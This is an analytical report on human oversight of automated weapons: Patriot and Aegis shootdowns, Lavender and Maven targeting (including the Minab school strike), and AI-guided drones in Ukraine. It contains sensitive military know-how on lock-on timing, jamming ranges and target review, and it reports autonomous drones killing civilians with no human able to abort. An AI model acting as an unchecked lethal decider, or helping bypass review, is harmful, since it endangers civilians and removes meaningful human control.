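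Ding (2024) puts more weight on that last point, arguing that software development choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the 2003 shootdowns and to an earlier naval one, though human error also played a part. This is compatible with Hawley's explanation, which also traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

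### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships. CSET sets its modes beside Patriot's:

| Task | Aegis | Patriot | Level of the decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying by hand | Sailors evaluate each track | Operators evaluate each track | Not applicable |
| Identifying automatically | Three functions, usable singly or together: send IFF queries in a chosen area, label tracks, and remove false ones | One mode labels tracks | Not applicable |
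| Engaging with a human decision | Computer picks out threats and sailors engage them | Computer picks out and ranks threats and operators engage them | 4–5 |
| Engaging automatically | Computer fires at threats that meet set criteria unless someone halts it | Same | 6 |

Aegis crews have finer control than Patriot crews over which parts of identification to automate, but CSET finds that the main difference was how the two services used their systems. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews to trust it, while the Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified Navy officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

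As evidence of the Navy's caution, CSET quotes a 1991 training manual's warning that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. But the manual also tells sailors that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Sailors following that advice would have had as much reason to fire at the silent Tornado as the Patriot crew did. The manual also dates from three years after the Navy's own disaster, so it cannot show what crews learned before the disaster.

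On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's accounts. The crew reported a descending F-14 fighter, but according to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sent the IFF code that the control tower had given it.

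The crew labeled the aircraft an F-14 because of a brief IFF reply of a kind they associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had first set the equipment's search area on the airfield, and the area did not automatically follow a selected aircraft, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. After a sailor announced an F-14, hardly anyone in the control room questioned it.

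The altitude error is harder to explain. When the airliner was between 12 and 15 miles away, a sailor began to report that it was descending, although the sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Medical specialists suggested that the sailor might have experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story reject information that does not fit it.

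Senior officers disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to deal with the aircraft during a gun battle.

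CSET writes that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe contradicts this in his endorsement of the investigation, writing that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to do so. The Aegis sensors supplied accurate measurements, but the crew misidentified the aircraft. With the Tornado, the Patriot computer made the misidentification and the crew accepted it. In both cases, the person who decided to fire was relying on analysis by other people or a machine and had little time to check it.

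CSET concludes that an organisation's rules and training can encourage automation bias, and that a preference for human judgement does not prevent accidents. The evidence supports both points, but it cannot show which service had the safer approach, because it consists of a few accidents in very different conditions. The *Vincennes* crew, for example, were under far more pressure from other events than the Patriot crews.

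After the *Vincennes* investigation, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy then spent more than ten years on research. According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded that good decisions depend on situation awareness, which depends on technical and tactical expertise, and that crews need to train as teams for ambiguous situations. The Army could have drawn on the *Vincennes* case long before 2003, but Hawley found no mention of it in the documents of the programme responsible for human performance on Patriot.

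### What changed after 2003

The quickest change took the firing decision away from Patriot crews. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in the campaign, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to intercept, so the war did not test whether approval could have arrived in time. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, according to Hawley.

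The British measures dealt with the missing IFF reply. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF with a control authority after take-off, and modifying the Tornado so that a cockpit warning appeared for every kind of IFF failure. The UK Ministry of Defence was implementing these recommendations in 2004. They would help a Patriot crew even if the crew was no better at questioning its computer.

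The US Army revised Patriot's software and added a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The centre was meant to give the people making firing decisions a fuller picture than two operators had in a van. Preparations lasted until the summer of 2006. In the test that followed, Hawley writes, attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent".

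The unit taking part had not reached its training objectives, so that result does not prove the new design was bad. An Army assessment found that the new software demanded more of operators than the existing training standard provided. Even so, the request to release the software mostly ignored the human performance problems.

By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added oversight of engagement decisions. Army training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to query the system about its classifications. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer for less experienced crews to practice complex decisions. But Hawley reported that courses were not substantially longer and that operators still left the job before becoming truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred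 in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

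## Target recommendation systems in Gaza and in US headquarters

Patriot crews had at most a minute to decide because something seemed to be flying towards them. Staff who choose ground targets usually have longer, because a building doesn't move and an army that misses a person today can look for them again tomorrow. But when software proposes thousands of targets, reviewers may spend less time on each one than a Patriot crew had.

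This problem arises with two decision support systems: Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which American headquarters used in the 2026 war with Iran. The people who review the systems' proposals count as operators because they can stop an attack before it starts.

### Lavender's scores

The main public account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that the Lavender system used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The score expressed how likely the person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained the system on data about known members, so it looked for people who resembled them.

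A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Its examples of useful clues include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The commander wanted such a machine because people were a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets.

Someone has to decide what score makes a person a target. According to the officers, the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, and its length depended on where the army set the threshold. With a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. Whoever set the threshold therefore made a decision about thousands of people at once, and that decision may have mattered more than any later approval of a single name.

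About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

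Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but that figure is rough. If the sample contained 300 names, the true number could plausibly be from about 2,400 to 5,000, and it would change whenever the army changed the threshold. Being on the list did not mean that a person would be attacked. The staff were checking whether people had links to Hamas, which is a different question from whether the law of war allows an attack on them.

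Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the target is a woman. If half of the 3,700 were women, the check would catch 1,850 mistakes and miss 1,850. But the officers described mistakes involving people such as police officers, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone a militant once owned. Most of these were probably men. If only one in ten was a woman, the check would catch 370 mistakes and miss 3,330.

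### How long a review of 37,000 names takes

Multiplying the reported review time per name by the number of names gives the total time officers spent reviewing the list, if they reviewed every name at that pace. The other rows show how long slower reviews would have taken. The team of 20 reviewers is hypothetical.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | For each of 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
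| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | about 10 hours |
| 10 minutes | about 6,170 hours | about 310 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 1,850 hours |

The team could review the whole list in one long day at 20 seconds per name, but would need about 46 working weeks at an hour per name. By then, many of the people would have moved and some of the intelligence would be out of date. A thorough review of the whole list was therefore hardly possible during the early weeks of the war, and would have required a shorter list.

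The operator of the depot gun had 22 seconds per drone, about as long as the officer who reviewed Lavender's targets had for each one. But the gun's operator only has to determine whether a drone is friendly, and a camera picture and a flight schedule may be enough for that. Nobody can establish in 20 seconds whether a stranger belongs to an armed group unless someone else has already investigated and recorded the findings clearly.

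The speed of the drone sets the gun operator's time limit, whereas the army set the officers' limit itself through the length of its list and the pace of its bombing. The Conversation describes another reported system, "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the military when a person on the list returned home, often to their family. An attack had to follow while the person was there, so this last step involved some urgency, but officers could have examined the evidence against that person days before the alert.

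### The Israeli military's account

The military rejects much of this. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, not a list of people the military may attack.

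The statement also describes the duties of analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the additional restrictions in the military's directives. For each attack, staff must also assess the expected military advantage and harm to civilians.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) compares the two accounts and asks what vetting followed the machine's initial recommendation. Both accounts could be true on this point, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. A directive can require an independent examination while an officer with a long list spends 20 seconds on each name.

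The two sides also disagree about what the software does, and this disagreement is harder to reconcile. A database that ranked people by the amount of intelligence pointing to them might fit parts of both descriptions, but the military specifically denies that its systems predict who is a terrorist. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence suggests speed mattered more than accuracy. Fortune (2024) also could not verify Abraham's sources.

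The officers' account is hard to dismiss because it is specific and comes from several people. But six officers cannot show how every unit worked, and the 20 seconds may apply only to a hurried period or a particular kind of target. The military's statement does not include how long analysts spent on each name or how many names they rejected, and publishing those figures could strengthen its case.

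### Maven, from sensor data to a proposed target

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to such work. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how people use it.

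Suppose headquarters staff are looking for the rocket launcher under the trees. Maven first combines data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label.

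Next, a user selects the launcher, and Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. It can rank them, and the user can compare how far away each is, how soon it could strike and how much fuel it needs. The request then goes to the people with authority to approve it. If they do, a user sends the order through the same system and later watches the results on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this previously took eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

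The analyst's check of the yellow boxes was important in earlier versions of Maven. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. An analyst who approved every label without looking would have passed on about 40 errors in every 100 labels, and more than 70 in poor conditions.

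CSIS reports that the system has improved greatly since then. Better labels save work, but they may make the remaining errors harder to catch, as in the laboratory experiments where wrong advice did more harm when it came from a more reliable computer.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. It is also the source of the best-known figure on the system, that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

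The comparison measures efficiency, and Probasco gives no error rates for either cell. The newer cell fired at practice targets, with nobody hiding and no civilians nearby. Many of her interviewees had also helped to build or fund the system. The figure is good evidence that Maven removes a lot of labour, but it does not show that 20 people can judge targets as carefully as 2,000.

Much of the lost labour was probably data collection rather than judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people could do at most a third of that, even if Maven collected all the data. Cukor's percentages were surely not exact measurements, but they suggest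 that staff reductions on this scale cut the time for analysis as well as for data collection.

The Army's goal leaves even less time. Its leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people share the work equally and each decision needs only one of them, each person has 72 seconds per decision. If an analyst and a second person must both review each target, each has 36 seconds. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a version of the goal in which the system and soldiers help one commander process all 1,000, which would give that commander 3.6 seconds for each.

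Many of those decisions might be easy, such as dismissing a tractor that the software had marked as a tank. If 900 of them took one second each, the commander would have 45 minutes left for the other 100, or 27 seconds apiece, which would still be a short time to approve an attack.

### Users who could switch it off

The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon approved the software's output and also helped improve the software. Engineers from the companies worked beside them in exercises and on deployments, taught them to use the system, and noted what the soldiers found useful or frustrating. Every 90 days, the developers produced and tested a new version, and the corps tried it in an exercise. Probasco's team watched one of these exercises in June 2023.

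This taught users when the algorithms failed. Some soldiers noticed that one algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Users also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy falling. Soldiers had been sceptical of the system at first, and one had said bluntly that it didn't work. Probasco considers their later scepticism justified because it came from experience.

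The Patriot crews of 2003 had nothing like this. The Scarlet Dragon soldiers were much closer to the kind of operator that Hawley wanted.

This arrangement probably cannot survive Maven's growth. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Most of those users will probably never work beside a developer. They also cannot detect every kind of fault by watching the screen. A soldier can see that a yellow box is mislabeled by comparing the label with the picture inside the box, but a label from an old database entry may have no picture to check it against.

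### Language models, agents and the war with Iran

In March 2026, the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. By then the system also included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to CSIS, these models can answer an analyst's questions, look for patterns in thousands of detections, and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

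The model in use was Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic then refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. If another model replaces Claude, Maven's users would have to learn the new model's weaknesses, since what they know about Claude's mistakes may not apply to it.

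In June, the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. According to NDTV, Stanley said that human judgement would remain central to every targeting decision. An agent that searched for targets and prepared strike options without being asked would be the kind of partner anticipated in the April targeting doctrine.

In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS considers would have been possible before Maven. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One of the first-day targets gives reason to doubt CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement.

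### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the targeting is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

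The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2017, it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility in 2026.

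The site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes.

The officials said that some people at Centcom relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes the software, said that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It also said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, which it considered the government's job.

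Officials also blamed the rush to finalise targets and the cuts to units that work to prevent civilian harm. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

A CNN report from July describes a somewhat different failure. In the version carried by KEYT, senior commanders bypassed warnings, in important databases, that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

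Both accounts could be correct, because the staff who expected a warning from Maven may not have been the commanders who ignored the warnings elsewhere. Better software might have helped if staff received no warning, but probably not if commanders received warnings and overrode them.

The precise role of AI is unknown. Nobody has shown publicly whether an algorithm or a person moved the school onto the list for the first day, whether Claude processed any information about it, or how long each reviewer looked at it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* correctly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school independently. The Pentagon has not released its findings, although The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had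 been nearly complete for months.

UN investigators announced in September that they had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported. An attacker has a duty to verify targets whether or not its staff use AI.

The original mistake does not seem to have come from AI. The classification was years old, and people working by hand from the same database could have attacked the same building. If the officials are right, Maven added speed and a mistaken belief that something had checked the data.

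Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already found some, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, NDTV reported. Such a comparison might well have helped here, since a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But reviewers may then treat the absence of a flag as proof that the target is sound, an expectation some Centcom staff already had.

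### From inquiry to signature

Placing both systems on the four stages makes it easier to see what their reviewers were approving. Lavender has two columns because accounts of it differ.

| Stage | Lavender, according to the officers | Lavender, according to the military | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Draws on surveillance of most residents | Brings together intelligence sources | Merges data from many sensors and databases |
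| Analysing it | Scores each person | Cross-references sources for an analyst | Labels objects for an analyst to confirm |
| Choosing an action | Lists people as targets, and an officer approves | Analyst examines each target independently | Proposes and ranks options, and people decide |
| Carrying it out | Military crews attack | Military crews attack | Military crews attack after an order |

In the officers' account, Lavender's analysis was nearly a choice of action, because a high enough score put someone on a list for attack. In the military's account, the database did not recommend anyone, so the choice of action would be at level 1 or 2 of the 1978 scale. Maven can range from about level 3 to level 5, depending on whether users compare several options or receive one.

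Strictly, neither system reaches level 5, where the computer carries out the approved action, because people carry out the attacks. But the difference is small for the reviewer, who approves a proposal, after which others attack without reconsidering the decision.

Level 5 requires human approval but does not specify what the person must know, look at or do first. One reviewer may spend an hour examining a recent satellite image, finding out where the label came from and telephoning a specialist. Another may only read the label before approving. The log records a human approval in both cases, but only the first reviewer has carried out a real review, in which evidence could have changed the decision.

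Invented figures illustrate how much it can matter whether reviewers investigate targets or only sign off on them. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If reviewers who investigate catch 80 of the errors and also reject 5 per cent of the 900 correct proposals, they approve 875 targets, of which 20, or about 2 per cent, are wrong. Reviewers who only sign approve all 1,000, of which 10 per cent are wrong.

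The number of refusals is a useful clue to which kind of review took place, but it is not proof. The first group refused 125 proposals and the second refused none. Reviewers would also refuse nothing if the software were perfect, and a nervous reviewer might refuse at random. Still, a headquarters that cannot say how often its reviewers refuse has little basis for claiming that they exercise judgement.

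Adding more reviewers helps only if they use different evidence. If three people each catch 70 per cent of errors independently, fewer than 3 per cent of errors will get past all three. If they all consult the same outdated record, they will all miss the same error. By doctrine and custom, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all have a part in approving an American strike. Having so many reviewers offered little protection at Minab if each of them accepted the site's classification without checking it.

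Taking a fresh look at every target on the first day's list would have been feasible. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for fifty analysts. Centcom's former civilian-harm team of ten would have needed 50 hours each, and its one remaining member, working alone, would have needed more than 12 working weeks. It is uncertain whether the team would have questioned the school in its usual checks, but an analyst who spent half an hour with a recent image would have had a good chance of noticing the football pitch.

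## Drones that guide themselves to the target in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone pilots usually see their target live through a camera on the drone, whereas the analysts who prepared the Minab strike relied on records that were years out of date. Many of the pilots fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry an explosive and crash into the target. However, pilots often lose the picture seconds before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a target, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link is lost. Soldiers also call this last-mile guidance or target lock.

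Kateryna Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). Her interviewees explained why the last stretch to the target is so hard to fly by hand. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills, buildings and sometimes Ukraine's own jamming also block the signal. Even when the signal gets through, it can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 40 kilometres per hour travels 22 to 33 metres.

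### From take-off to impact

Manufacturers told Bondar that one of the most widely used guidance systems is the VGI-9. An attack with it goes as follows:

| Step | What the pilot does | What the software does | Can the pilot stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function | Nothing yet | Yes |
| Flight to the area | Flies by video and watches a reading that warns of jamming | Holds height, speed and direction if the pilot turns on cruise control | Yes, while the link works |
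| Search | Looks for a target and checks it in an enlarged part of the picture | Shows the picture | Yes, by not locking on |
| Lock | Marks the target | Takes over the flying | Only while the link works |
| Final approach | Makes small corrections if the link still works | Follows the target and steers into it | Only while the link works |

The pilot turns on a module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, with a single switch. A red square then appears around the target. One algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

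If a pilot locks a drone onto a target from 500 metres, the drone flies at 20 metres per second and a jammer covers the last 250 metres, the drone hits after 25 seconds but the pilot loses contact after 12.5. With a lag of two or three seconds, the pilot has about ten seconds to notice a problem and react. If the pilot locks on at 250 metres, there is no time to react. The decision to lock on is therefore the last chance to intervene that a pilot can count on.

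The pilot is in the loop because a person chose the target. But the lock changes what happens when the link fails. Moving the depot gun from level 5 to level 6 similarly changed what happened when its operator failed to answer. If jamming cuts the link, a drone under manual control usually misses, but a locked drone continues to the target. If an ambulance then stops beside the target in the last ten seconds, nobody can call off the attack. Nobody can call back an artillery shell in flight either, although a gunner never had the pilot's view of the target.

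### How often the drones hit

The published figures differ greatly in who produced them.

| Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Most FPV missions succeed 10–15 per cent of the time, and those of highly skilled pilots 30–50 per cent | Front-line operators, in interviews with CSIS |
| Guidance raises success from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent | People from several military organisations and companies, in interviews with CSIS |
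| Guidance raises hit rates two to five times | The Fourth Law, which sells the module |
| Six of seven companies' drones hit a moving vehicle at least twice in three attempts | Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, its defence innovation cluster, in a trial |

CSIS concludes that guidance makes success three to four times more likely for ordinary pilots. For a highly skilled pilot, the success rate rises from 30–50 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which is 1.4 to 2.7 times higher. Success means hitting within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

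The same study found that one or two guided drones could do work that used to take eight or nine. This agrees with the hit rates, since an army needs about eight drones per hit at a 12 per cent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But the drone numbers and the hit rates come from the same round of interviews, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The trial, in September 2026, is better evidence. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting on each attempt, the chance of at least two hits in three is

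3*p*² − 2*p*³

At a hit rate of 75 per cent, this comes to 84 per cent, or about six companies in seven, compared with only 6 per cent at a hit rate of 15 per cent. The result therefore fits the figures from Bondar's interviews, but with so few flights it would also fit a true rate of 55 or 90 per cent. The ministry did not mention jamming, smoke or decoys when it described the trial, and results at the front are probably worse.

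The ministry also announced that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. This figure is a count of hits, not a hit rate, so it partly reflects the number of guided drones in use. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

The guidance is cheap. Bondar put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the company now quotes prices from $150 and says this adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone. At $150, that percentage would be right for a drone costing $750 to $1,500. For a $400 drone, about the cheapest available, the module adds nearly 40 per cent. Even then, if it only doubles the hit rate, each hit costs about 30 per cent less.

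### From flying to choosing

Flying an FPV drone by hand means controlling its pitch, roll, yaw and throttle at once, which takes many hours of practice. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. A Ukrainian military instructor told Bondar that training had shrunk to hours or even minutes, and ZIR System, a company that makes targeting software, says operators learn the basics in a day and improve with practice. These times probably leave out some of the training a pilot needs, because a pilot using the VGI-9 still flies to the target area by hand, and Ukrainian drone schools teach both manual and guided flight.

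The pilot also has to decide when to lock on to the target. In combat, the software recognises targets from about a kilometre away on average. If a jammer covers the last 300 metres, the pilot has 700 metres to lock on, which takes 35 seconds to fly at 20 metres per second. Earlier software recognised targets from only 300 metres, which left almost no time, and fog or darkness can still shorten the range. A pilot who locks on too early may mark a shape that is too small to identify.

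The software can follow a decoy as steadily as a real target, and both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does. It will not detect that a tank's crew has abandoned it or that soldiers beside a truck are surrendering, so the pilot has to notice this before locking on.

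Some software also takes over part of the search. ZIR's software detects objects by itself from a kilometre away and can recognise types including infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a minivan does not reveal who is inside it. A pilot who sees a box already drawn around the vehicle is in a similar position to the participants in Rovira's experiment, who became less accurate when the computer's advice was wrong. A day's training is enough to learn the switch but is unlikely to teach a pilot when to distrust the software's detections.

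### Why Ukraine wants fewer pilots at the front

Ukrainian drone operators have become prime targets for Russian forces, including a unit called Rubicon that hunts them. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a single week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. They are hard to replace because Ukraine is short of troops. The same article puts Ukrainian front-line units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength and cites Mykhailo Fedorov's disclosure, on becoming defence minister, that 200,000 troops were absent without leave.

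In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov described a plan to first let operators control battlefield drones from any Ukrainian city, and eventually make the drones autonomous. Remote operation protects pilots and still lets them choose the target. But it depends on a longer chain of communications, so a drone that can finish the attack alone becomes even more useful. The Hornet strike drone, for example, can lose its Starlink satellite connection in a steep dive, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment and was cited in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* in August 2026.

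A pilot can watch and steer a drone until impact if it trails a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale. However, the cable limits how far away the pilot can be, so these drones do little for an army that wants its pilots out of danger.

### Drones that choose for themselves

By late 2026, both Russia and Ukraine had tested drones that pick their own targets, but operators still chose most targets. Zhluktenko said in August that all the systems deployed on the battlefield still largely had a human in the loop. There are no reliable counts of drones with any autonomous functions, but they seem to be a small share of the millions of drones both sides have used, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

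The earliest reported case dates from about mid-2024. A Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls it a one-off. The account comes largely from a company that makes such drones, and in August Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed. Bondar (2025) had found no full autonomy on the battlefield.

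Ukrainian analysts examined wreckage of a Russian drone called the V2U and found a small Nvidia computer able to run AI software. Versions recovered in late 2025 had no external communications equipment, so no operator could have guided them after launch.

The best-documented strike took place on 6 July 2026, when Russian operators sent about six small Molniya drones towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone's software was supposed to choose the exact target at the station, most likely propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

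Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, which is good evidence that nobody was flying them. The missing antennas do not prove that the software chose the target, since a drone could also use stored pictures of the terrain to reach a fixed point. The evidence that the software chose comes from code on the unencrypted computer, which Ukrainian officials said showed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Reporters saw two other drones that were largely intact, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that their computers were its Jetson Orin model.

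If the officials are right, people still made the larger decision by sending the drones to a petrol station. The software only chose among the objects there, which is a much narrower task than destroying everything near a front line. But the drone missed its target, and nobody could call off the attack if they saw people nearby.

Ukraine has run similar tests. Fedorov said the country had used a fully autonomous system for several months against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, without civilian casualties, according to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA capaces de elegir por sí*. After he was ousted as minister, he told the New York Times that the drone had not gone into mass production (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

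The operator's role also varies in air defence. In June, Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* described a Ukrainian interceptor that automates 95 per cent of an attack on a Shahed drone, though an operator selects the target and authorises the engagement. According to The Cipher Brief, the Octopus interceptor does not need a person to approve each interception.

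### What the human choice is worth

The Cipher Brief argues that human approval can become meaningless, even with a human formally in the loop, when there are more targets than anyone can review. Its main example is Avengers, Ukrainian software that identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate these targets.

Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds. At ten minutes each, they would take 2,000 hours, or the working week of 50 analysts. An army short of people would find it hard to spare that many, but it could be done. The problem is worse when targets arrive together. If one pilot supervises ten drones that reach their targets within the same minute, the pilot has six seconds for each, about as little as the depot gun's operator had for each of four drones.

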